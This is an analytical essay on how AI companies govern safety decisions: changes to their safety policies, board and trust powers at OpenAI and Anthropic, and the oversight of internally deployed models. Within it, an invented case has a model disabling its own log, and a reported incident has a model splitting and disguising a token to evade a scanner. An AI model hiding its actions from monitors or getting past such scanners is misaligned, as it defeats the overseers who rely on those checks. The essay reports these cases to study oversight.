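At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which can't block a change. The board's vote for version 3.0 was unanimous, according to Slashdot's summary of the TIME report. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes a recommendation, then the company's leadership decides, much as it does for a launch.

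Anthropic used to promise to publish a new version of its policy before any change took effect. Since February it has promised to publish "prior to or on" the effective date. A day's notice would have satisfied the old wording, so the difference is small, but Anthropic can now announce a looser limit and apply it the same day. Anthropic also keeps a log of changes and its reasons for them. The log includes marked-up comparisons for most small revisions but not for version 3.0, which replaced nearly the whole text.

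California now requires large developers to publish and justify material changes to the safety frameworks they must have by law. But both companies keep their legal compliance documents separate from their voluntary policies, so the requirement may not cover every promise in those policies.

Karnofsky rejects the idea that Anthropic can revise its policy at any time, since this revision took him a year. But the friction he describes was inside the company. Staff and directors could slow the change, while outsiders first heard of it when it was finished.

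### Learning or retreat?

A company that changes one of its limits may be learning from new evidence about a danger or a safeguard, or it may be retreating only because the limit has become harder to keep. It is learning if the evidence would have led it to prefer the new rule even if the old one had been easy to keep. Most revisions involve some of both, and their timing can help to tell the two apart.

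Anthropic's first policy required a round of testing every three months. In 2024 the company finished one round three days late, then extended the interval to six months. It said the short interval had led to rushed work, and admitted that some tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, and so might have underestimated what the model could do. Allowing more time for each round was sensible, but models also improve a good deal in the extra three months, and finishing three days late is weak evidence that the interval had to double.

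The May 2025 revision looks more like a retreat. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders, such as employees with regular access to the weights. It began applying the standard the same month. Its stated reason was that weapons risks come mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. That may well be right, but Karnofsky gives a more practical reason, which is that protecting against such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available.

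In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for models that automate AI research. It now counts the threshold as crossed only if overall progress speeds up. If progress from all other sources fell by half and AI tools doubled what remained, overall progress would stay level and the model wouldn't cross the threshold, however much of the work it did. Anthropic says the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement, which wouldn't be happening if progress stayed level. But the same threshold also determines when the company's promises to delay apply, and Anthropic narrowed it while its models were taking over a growing share of its research.

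The February rewrite partly reflects what Anthropic had learned. Nobody knew in 2023 how long a model could remain in the grey zone, and Anthropic spent money trying to find out. It could have defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, and it deserves credit for refusing, since hardly anyone would have noticed. The argument about competitors, however, was not new. In 2023 METR had already described the danger of careful companies slowing down while careless ones rushed ahead, and Karnofsky himself says the poor prospects for regulation were already known. Anthropic therefore dropped the pause largely for a reason it had known about when it made the promise.

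### Making a limit harder to drop

A notice period would help if it applied only to changes that loosen a rule, so that a company could still tighten one overnight. In the invented company's case, suppose the pledge requires a six-month pause, no rival will join it, and the cost of 5 builds up evenly over the six months. With no notice period, the company can rewrite the pledge at a cost of 2 and save 3. With a four-month notice period, the wait costs about 3.3 and the rewrite another 2, which is more than the cost of the whole pause. Any notice period longer than about three and a half months makes rewriting cost more than pausing. A company that sees the problem coming can give notice early, but then staff, customers and governments have time to respond, which they didn't have in February.

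A contract could create the penalty of 6. A company might deposit money with a third party and lose it if it broke or loosened its limit. But a court would need to recognise the breach, and a judge can't easily decide whether a model's risk was "acceptable". Contracts suit measurable limits, such as a date or the size of a training run. The other party must also be willing to enforce the contract. Customers waiting for the new model would be willing to release the company from its promise, and a contract between competitors to slow down could break competition law.

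One reader of thezvi's essay suggested that Amodei sell an option to swap two OpenAI shares and $1,000 for one Anthropic share. OpenAI could buy it before slowing down. If Anthropic then broke its word and raced ahead, its shares would rise and OpenAI would collect part of the gain. This is a clever way to make a rival more willing to pause, but Anthropic would also have to pay if its shares rose because it had made a better product while keeping its promises.

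Fixed penalties also punish a company as much for abandoning a bad rule as for abandoning a good one, which is Karnofsky's main worry about binding commitments. Requiring an outsider's consent avoids this problem, because the outsider can ask for the evidence and approve a sensible change. This works only if the outsider gains nothing from the launch and the company can't remove the requirement without the outsider's consent.

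Anthropic could give its Long-Term Benefit Trust the right to approve changes to the policy, instead of the right to be consulted. It made the same change in April 2026 for a smaller matter, the choice of outside reviewers for its Risk Reports.

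## Can a board or a trust overrule the chief executive?

A right to approve policy changes would help the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) only if the trustees knew enough to refuse a change and the company followed their decision. The second condition can be hard to meet. OpenAI's board used its authority to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was chief executive again five days later.

### How much a board really decides

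Aghion and Tirole's first example of a principal and an agent is a board and its management. In their model, the board learns for itself how good each possible project is with probability E, and the executive does so with probability e. The board follows its own judgement when it is informed and accepts the executive's proposal when only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

Directors who meet a few times a year might be informed about 20% of cases (E = 0.2), while an executive who is there every day might be informed about 90% (e = 0.9). The board then uses its own judgement in 20% of cases and follows the executive's proposal in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. In the remaining 8% nobody is informed, and in the model nothing goes ahead. The executive effectively makes 72 of every 92 decisions, or 78%, although the board has formal authority over all of them.

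The calculation assumes that each side learns everything or nothing, that one side's chance of learning doesn't depend on whether the other succeeds, and that their interests overlap enough for an uninformed board to gain by approving the executive's proposal. It also assumes that the directors can investigate without the executive's help, which is doubtful at an AI company, where most of what directors know comes from management. The executive therefore partly controls E.

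A board has less reason to investigate the more it trusts the executive. Suppose his favourite project gives the board, on average, 80% of what its own favourite would. Raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 then raises the board's expected result from 78% to 86% of the best possible. If his favourite is worth only 30% to the board, the same increase raises the result from 42% to 64%. Directors who trust their chief executive therefore have little reason to look closely, so they are unlikely to find out if they are wrong to trust him.

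In Aghion and Tirole's model, closer scrutiny also discourages effort, because an executive who expects the board to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects. They contrast this with cases such as embezzlement, where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong and more checking improves behaviour. A clear safety limit makes a director's job more like looking for embezzlement, because she can check whether staff ran a required test without knowing which AI model is best.

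Many boards let the executive act first and step in afterwards only if they must. In Aghion and Tirole's version, reversing a decision does some harm of its own, so the board does it only when it would prevent more harm than it causes. OpenAI's directors badly misjudged how much harm a reversal would cause.

### OpenAI, November 2023

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors voted to dismiss Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three people from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had made their job harder, but they gave no examples. Under a structure that Altman had helped to design, they owed shareholders no duty to increase profits, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*.

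Toner gave examples later, on a podcast in May 2024. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had once told the directors that OpenAI's joint safety board with Microsoft had approved three additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

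All of these complaints are about E. The directors thought that they couldn't oversee a company whose chief executive decided what they knew.

The directors' own evidence had a similar weakness, because it was partly second-hand. In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Much of it rested on screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he hadn't checked some of the claims with the people they concerned. He didn't show Altman the memo because he expected him to make the problem disappear. The directors may well have been right about Altman, but they chose not to publish their case, and they needed about 770 employees to accept it on trust.

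Within three days of Altman's firing, more than 700 OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. Even Sutskever, who had voted to fire him, signed it. He later testified that he hadn't expected staff to feel strongly either way.

Microsoft made the threat believable. It had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board, and it heard of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. It also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to its technology, so when it offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, the staff could expect to continue much the same work at Microsoft. The directors would have been left with a company without employees. Employees also had money at stake, because many were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Time lists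 venture capitalists, Microsoft and the staff among those who pressed for Altman's return. He came back on terms that removed Toner, McCauley and Sutskever from the board.

Aghion and Tirole's basic model couldn't have predicted the OpenAI staff's threat to quit, because it leaves out the subordinate's option to leave. They justify the omission by assuming that the superior never chooses anything that makes the subordinate worse off than doing nothing would. But OpenAI's board made a choice that most of the staff thought would ruin them.

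The staff's power therefore helped a chief executive whom the board did not trust on safety processes, among other things. A safety team benefits from that power only if it can persuade the rest of the staff, most of whom work on research and products and own shares.

The crisis is weaker evidence about what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model. Emmett Shear, chief executive for the last days of the crisis, wrote that the board hadn't removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had led to the removal. It found that the old directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct hadn't required them to remove him. Directors with a test result they could show everyone might have kept much of the staff on their side, particularly in 2026,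 when hundreds of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter about controlling the pace of AI.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) gives the directors a less drastic way to contest a single launch than dismissing the chief executive. The board created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, but he was no longer on it when it became an independent oversight committee that September. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) lists its members as Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; D'Angelo, the only one of the four rebel directors to keep his seat; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's general counsel.

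The committee and the full board could together delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with their safety concerns. The company's leadership would brief the committee on the tests for major models, and the committee would get reports on what happened after release. OpenAI also promised it regular contact with the safety and security teams. This contact may matter most, because it lets the directors learn things that haven't passed through the chief executive first.

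The committee's powers grew in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the new company's directors. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object, since they supervise charities there, and they set conditions:

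- The SSC stays with the Foundation and can demand extra safeguards, up to halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release to go ahead.
- Its chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and see its information.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.

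The first condition fills a gap, because nothing in OpenAI's framework would have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra for dishonesty. The committee, however, could have stopped the model simply because it found the test results alarming. The last condition protects a director who votes for an expensive delay from the complaint that she wasted investors' money.

Apart from Kolter, the same people, including Altman, sat on both boards at the start. If the company's directors had neglected safety then, the Foundation's directors would have had to remove mostly themselves.

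Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the committee has used its power. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release or demanded changes, citing confidentiality. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Executives may be avoiding launches they expect the committee to refuse, which outsiders wouldn't see, or the committee may approve whatever they propose. Publishing a yearly count of the changes the committee had demanded would help outsiders tell which is happening without revealing any secrets.

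The three researchers dismissed in October 2026 at least thought the committee worth writing to.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

While OpenAI was in turmoil, investors and clients asked Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't. A spokesperson said in December 2023 that Anthropic's trust "could not remove the CEO or President", according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that the trust could remove them.

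I think Hadfield has the stronger argument. The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in Anthropic's 2026 prospectus either. But the trustees can elect and remove a majority of the directors, and directors can dismiss a chief executive. The extra step makes a sudden dismissal less likely, since the trustees would have to find directors willing to do it. Israel also pointed out that those directors, like any others, owe duties to shareholders. But Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and a court would probably accept a dismissal they had considered carefully.

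The trust elects four of the seven directors. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026) worked out who held the seats in early October 2026. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, represented the common shareholders, and Yasmin Razavi represented investors with preferred shares. The trust had chosen Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

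The empty seat mattered because, under the rules then in force, the chief executive broke tied votes unless he had a conflict of interest. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three hadn't, Amodei could have decided the matter in his own favour. With a fourth director, the trust's side would have won four to three. The trustees could have appointed one but left the seat empty for about five months.

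The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms. Anthropic states in its prospectus that they have no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, 2026). They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give, but they must also approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on rivals' behaviour.

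In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trust a say over outside reviews of Risk Reports and formalised a requirement to brief the trustees regularly. Briefings inform the trustees only as much as the people giving them want. The trustees could learn from an outside review something that management hadn't noticed or would have preferred to leave out, so the say over these reviews is probably the most useful of the new powers.

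The trustees also have to understand what they read. The original five included Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, who left in 2024 to work for the US government. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and the newest member in Anthropic's announcement is Ben Bernanke, who ran the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust still looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Bernanke has far more experience than most AI researchers of making enormous decisions with poor information. But a trustee who can't tell a serious test failure from a harmless one will usually have to rely on someone else's judgment, and that person then has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority.

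### Who could change the trust?

When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power over the board. Anthropic presented this as a safeguard in case an untested design failed. It hadn't published the trust agreement by October 2026, so loops could only presume that such a mechanism still existed. The certificate of incorporation gave shareholders no way to bypass the trustees, since converting the trustees' special share into ordinary stock required their consent.

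Anthropic's stock market listing changed how votes in the company are distributed. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds this share. Employees other than the founders get another class of share, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and the employees together to overrule the trust.

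If he is right, Anthropic's rules give formal power to the same alliance that defeated OpenAI's board, a chief executive backed by his staff. This protects the trust well against investors, who can no longer gather the votes to change it over the founders' objections. It protects the trust much less if the trustees' dispute is with Amodei himself and he has persuaded his colleagues. The arrangement still has some merit, because trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, and somebody has to be able to correct them. Anthropic's staff may also care more about safety than most investors do, though they would be voting on a dispute in which delay could cost them a lot of money.

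Amodei can't decide alone how to use the founders' share. Each founder still at the company has one vote on the matter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so he and his sister need the support of two of the other five. If no majority of the founders can agree, their votes generally follow those of the ordinary shareholders, according to Popular AI. A split among the founders over safety would therefore give public investors real influence over the outcome.

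### What the listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The trust kept its four seats after the listing, and public shareholders can't outvote the trust or the founders, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors who dislike a pause can sell their shares but can't replace the board. In a message that day, Amodei promised that Anthropic "will not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

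Because the trust has the power to elect most of Anthropic's board, Nasdaq treats the company as "controlled" and excuses it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on that committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). She also chairs the board, so she runs its meetings and helps to pick candidates for it. The trust still has the final say on its own four directors. The board also has a safety and risk committee, made up of Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience in an industry that can't sell a product until regulators accept the evidence for it, but neither man is a specialist in AI.

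Voting rules can't free a company from its financial obligations. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the listing and a private sale of shares brought in roughly $105 billion more. Together, these funds would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, but only about a quarter of the total. Anthropic can therefore afford a pause of some months much more easily than before the listing. A stop of several years would be harder to afford, because the company has already agreed to pay for the computers that its future models are supposed to need.

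The suppliers are also investors. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought the privately sold shares, and Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. Anthropic gives its strategic partners mainly non-voting stock, but investors can have influence without votes. Microsoft had no vote at OpenAI in 2023, but it had computers and could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Amazon and Google also have the computers and the means to hire.

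Employees' shares could matter in a similar dispute. Staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, but most existing holders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. If the board dismissed Amodei or announced a long halt during those months, it would cut the value of shares that employees couldn't yet sell. The founders have even more at stake, about $20 billion each at the offer price, while the trustees have no such stake. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal financial motive but doesn't remove it.

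The listing may have given outsiders a new way to challenge the board. In Delaware, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance its purpose against profit. At a private company they must own 2% of the shares, but at a listed one $2 million worth is enough. That is about 24,000 Anthropic shares at the offer price, which a safety charity could afford. The charity would probably lose, because courts defer to directors who were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, but its lawsuit might force the company to show how the directors decided.

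The founders' control ends once most of them have left. Their special share then disappears and the board divides into three groups serving three-year terms, The Standard reports. This structure slows an outsider's attempt to take over the company, and the trust would then have the most power over the board. But if AI develops as fast as Amodei expects, the most important safety decisions will come while the founders are still there.

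### Where a founder or a parent company holds the votes

*Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Anthropic's arrangement with those at the companies Zuckerberg and Musk control. Neither man shares the choice of directors with a body like Anthropic's trust.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, held about 61% of its votes in 2025 with roughly 13% of its shares. His directors could vote to dismiss him, but he could then replace them, so they have little reason to try. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety. The Straits Times reports that for years before that, the company had resisted shareholders who tried to raise the subject at its annual meetings. The shareholders had identified a real problem but could not make the company act on it.

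xAI began in 2023 as a public benefit corporation but gave up that status the following year. It now belongs to SpaceX, whose own listing in June 2026 concentrated power with Elon Musk. A safety officer at xAI who disagrees with him can appeal to a board, but its members know that he controls the company.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, partly so that a single company wouldn't control the most powerful AI, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Alphabet can therefore easily overrule the head of its AI laboratory, while neither OpenAI's board nor Anthropic's trust can count on overruling its company's chief executive.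 Alphabet could use that power to stop a reckless launch or to push through one that Hassabis wanted to delay.

A founder who controls the shareholder vote can be cautious without risking his job. Zuckerberg could halt a training run and remain chief executive however far the share price fell, while a chief executive without such votes might worry about a revolt by investors. But the company's caution then depends on one man's opinion, and if he changes his mind, his safety staff have nobody above him to persuade.

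## What can internal oversight not do when one company alone holds the system?

A founder with most of the votes can ignore his board. Even a chief executive whom the directors could dismiss at any time controls most of the information they would need to make that decision.

### What the leadership controls

The chief executive and senior managers decide who may use the company's strongest model and for what. The logs and test results are on the company's computers, and people who report to those managers write the summaries. The managers also set the safety staff's pay and can fire them. They write the safety framework, or at least propose changes to it. They also control the means of stopping a model. Inc. Russia describes one such system at OpenAI, the Control Room, which is used to halt research jobs centrally.

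Managers in every industry control premises, records and payroll, but outsiders can usually get hold of the product. A magazine can buy a car and crash it, and a chemist can buy a drug and analyse it. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model this way, because it isn't for sale.

Executives who agree with a safety warning will usually act on it even if no rule requires it, so a safeguard matters most when they disagree. A safeguard that needs them to pass on a report, grant access or leave an officer in her job then depends on people who think the warning is mistaken. They can undermine the safeguard without openly defying it by judging that the model falls just below a threshold, asking for one more round of tests, or answering a director's question accurately but briefly.

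Many executives follow rules they dislike because they would lose people's trust, and perhaps some staff, if they broke one. But that happens only if somebody finds out, and executives also have a good deal of influence over whether anyone does.

### A model that executives want to keep using

Suppose the invented company has cancelled Thursday's launch, but its 3,000 employees are still using the model, which now writes most of the code for its successor. After her two weeks, the researcher has found that the oddly worded instruction wasn't the cause, and that the model turns off its log when the log would show it breaking a rule. The head of safety advises withdrawing the model from everybody until staff have fixed it. The chief executive thinks closer monitoring is enough and doesn't want to lose two months of research.

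| Safeguard | What it needs from the executives | What happens without their cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The head of safety's advice | That they follow it | The model stays in use |
| A second officer's signature | That they treat continued use as a new decision | The model probably stays in use while the two argue |
| A threshold in the safety framework | That they classify the model as above it | The duty to add safeguards never begins |
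| Automatic monitoring | That nobody loosens the alarm or restarts a stopped job | It works until somebody changes the settings |
| A board committee | That its briefings mention the dispute | It can act only if it hears from someone else |
| An anonymous complaint to the board | That they leave the channel alone | The directors hear of the dispute, but the model stays in use |
| Staff who refuse to work with the model | Nothing | It works if enough people refuse and the company needs them |

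A launch can't go ahead until both people sign, but withholding the second signature may have no effect on a model that is already running. The officer would need the power to withdraw the model, and Anthropic doesn't clearly include that power among its Responsible Scaling Officer's duties.

The complaint and the board committee are much stronger together, because the complaint supplies information that the committee has the authority to act on. The directors could order the chief executive to withdraw the model. They would then have to find out whether anyone had carried out the order, probably by asking his staff. If they didn't believe the answer, they could dismiss him, but they would run the same risk that OpenAI's directors ran in 2023. An outside assessor with access to the logs, or a legal duty to report, could give them another source of information.

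### No customers and no launch date

A public launch makes the safety staff's job easier. Someone has to make a decision by the launch date, and afterwards customers complain, researchers probe the model and competitors look for faults. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that internal use produces no such signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to tell them.

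Internal systems also tend to change continuously, because no customer needs a stable version. Staff might retrain a model on company data one week, connect it to another system the next, and later let it start training runs by itself. None of these steps looks like a launch, so it is unclear when to repeat the safety tests. Companies also often do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with even harmful requests.

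Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem for regulators, who need information about internal systems before they know what information to demand. Directors can face the same problem, because a director who has never heard of a model can't ask for its test results.

Outside testing often comes too late to affect internal use. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, OpenAI said that outsiders completed their safety tests only after broad internal deployment. The testers could still influence the release, but many of OpenAI's staff were already using the model.

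Companies have strong reasons to keep such models running. Daily Sabah reports that a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A company that withdraws a model like that loses one of its best research tools and gets little public credit for being careful.

Internal use of a model can be dangerous even when the model is also on the market, so Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, look at what a model does inside the company, such as AI research or producing training data. They want companies to disclose who has access, how long models work without a person steering them, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool its monitors. They also want companies to report what share of the changes to the training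 process a human expert reviews. A director could follow that last figure from one quarter to the next without understanding the code. If it fell from 60% to 15%, she would know that something important had changed, provided the company counted honestly.

Charnock and colleagues accept that publishing some of this could reveal research plans or push rivals to automate faster. They would give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

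### A team and a board for internal use

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at the evaluation group Apollo Research, proposed a system for governing internal deployment before most companies had one. Co-author Mikita Balesni was one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026.

Stix and colleagues argue that a company may gain more from a model that can do AI research by using it than by selling access to it. The model can automate the company's scarcest and most expensive work, and secrecy keeps rivals from benefiting. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did, and a later system might only ever be used inside the company. Stix and colleagues worry that a model secretly pursuing its own goals could corrupt the models it helped to build, and that a few people could gain enormous power before anyone outside the company knew the technology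 existed.

Under the proposal, an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would test each highly advanced system before employees used it. The team would also enforce limits on access and report its test results to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether staff could use the system. If the board approved, it would set rules on who could use the system and for what. For example, it might give security researchers full access and salespeople none. The board could review usage every day, audit permissions and demand outside tests.

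They would prefer to have outside experts on the board rather than employees. If the systems became important to national security, government officials could sit on the board instead.

The proposal relies on many imperfect safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. This helps much only if the safeguards fail for different reasons. Suppose that each of five safeguards misses a danger 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all five miss it in about one case in 3,000. Now suppose that all five need the executives' cooperation, and that the executives withhold it in 2% of cases. All five then fail in at least one case in 50. A sixth safeguard that also needed their cooperation would barely help, but one that worked without it would reduce the failures to about one case in 250, even if it too missed 20% of dangers.

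The overseeing board is supposed to be that sixth safeguard, but the company would appoint it, and its decisions would be based on a report by the company's employees. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that an outside board may fail if others have the authority to disband or overrule it, citing what happened at OpenAI. A board of government officials would be harder for executives to remove, but it would also give whichever government is in power a say over a very powerful technology.

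Companies have since adopted much of the testing and technical control, but far less of the independent decision-making. Google DeepMind's safety framework now covers internal deployment, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Anthropic includes some internal models in its Risk Reports. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tightened its models' permissions and network access across its research systems. OpenAI also defines systemic risk to include harm from developing, storing and using its most advanced models, so the definition covers unreleased models.

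In July the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad internal use. The review that OpenAI has since added between research and internal use partly meets this request. The institute also wanted OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override the Safety Advisory Group, and found it unclear whether any body inside Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. At both OpenAI and Anthropic, executives and the staff they work with still make the ordinary decisions about internal use.

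### When the company needs fewer people

In the invented case, staff refusing to work was the only safeguard that needed nothing from the executives, but automation weakens it. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 researchers refuse to work on a model. If the researchers contribute equally and nobody covers for the absent, the company loses 20% of its output when people do all the research, but only 4% when models do 80% of it.

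Staff may not lose power steadily, because partial automation can strengthen some of those who remain. If models write all the code but five engineers have to approve each training run, those five can block every run, which gives them more power than any five engineers had before. They keep that power until the company lets a model approve the runs, and the company has an extra reason to do that if the engineers keep refusing. Anthropic's models already write most of its code, so the people worth watching are those whose approval the company still requires.

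Safety work is also becoming automated. Stix and colleagues quote Google DeepMind researchers who expect AI eventually to do "the vast majority of the cognitive labor relevant to AI safety". If a model reads the logs, grades the tests and drafts the risk assessment, the company may be relying on evidence from the system it is judging, or from a closely related model with the same faults. Anthropic warns that at this stage much of the key evidence could be suspect, because AI systems might have manipulated it. It recommends very high standards of evidence but can't yet specify which tests would meet them.

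This problem affects executives as much as safety staff. Aghion and Tirole argued that real authority often lies with whoever has the information, and here that could be the model. A chief executive who would be willing to stop a dangerous system may never receive the report that would persuade him to do so.

People can still check some of the evidence directly. In the invented case, the model misbehaved in six of 400 simulated jobs by turning off the log. If another model had left those six out of its summary of the tests, a researcher who read 100 of the original logs, chosen at random, would have had about an 82% chance of finding at least one. She would be looking for gaps in the logs. But someone has to give her time to read them, and they have to be stored where no model can edit them.

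### When the leaders are the danger

The executives in the examples so far have been mistaken or in a hurry, but executives could also use a powerful model for their own ends. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought published work on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Forethought broadly argues that people who attempt this have always needed help from many others, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse. AI systems could do much of that work instead. The risk grows if the systems are loyal to one leader, if somebody has hidden that loyalty, or if only a few people have access to the strongest systems.

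Internal deployment gives a few people access to the system by default. Stix and colleagues describe arrangements in which the whole company, selected teams or only the leadership can use a model, and in the narrowest version only the chief executive can. Restricting access protects against spies and careless employees, but it also removes the witnesses if the chief executive misuses the model.

Misuse can be less dramatic than a coup. Someone with the right permissions could edit a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before any user's question, to tell it to favour his own interests. Stix and colleagues cite reports that xAI's Grok 3 was at one point instructed to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An employee could have added that instruction without Musk's knowledge. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok was a public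 product. They would have had much less chance with a model that only xAI's staff could use.

Anthropic recommends that developers of AI able to automate research have an internal usage policy, with controls that stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it. The controls should also cover the most privileged technical employees, who may be able to do more than the chief executive without anybody noticing. This is a recommendation for the whole industry, not a promise. Anthropic itself plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and models. The policy doesn't specify who would receive an alert about the chief executive. If the alert went to someone he could dismiss, the control would be weakest against him, even though he has the most access.

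Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing the rule for nuclear weapons that no one person can act alone. A company could require two people from different parts of the organisation to approve any change to a powerful model's standing instructions, with one of them answering to the board. They also want researchers to develop "coup evaluations", which would test whether a model could help somebody seize power and whether it would. Such tests would be most useful on the version that the company's leaders use, which may have fewer restrictions than the one the testers receive.

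### What insiders can do better

People inside these companies can fairly reply that they know the most about their models, can act the fastest, and have stopped models when they found something wrong. In 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew a long-running model from its staff. When a scanner detected a login token and blocked the model, the model split the token into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them later. It wrote in its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner. Each step could look harmless, so somebody had to examine the whole sequence. An outside inspector who visited once a quarter would probably have missed it, and could hardly have withdrawn the model as quickly.

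Roon, who works at OpenAI, thought it was a good sign that the company had taken down a "well loved" system even though this slowed its own research. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, agreed that the decision was good news, but thought it was bad news that anyone would see it that way. He also warned that a company that keeps patching each new fault without finding the underlying problem is setting itself up for a disaster later.

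The insiders' reply is convincing when the fault is visible and the leaders agree that it is serious, as was the case with the long-running model. The other known pauses of 2026 don't show what happens when leaders disagree, because there is no public evidence that any of them went ahead over the leadership's objections.

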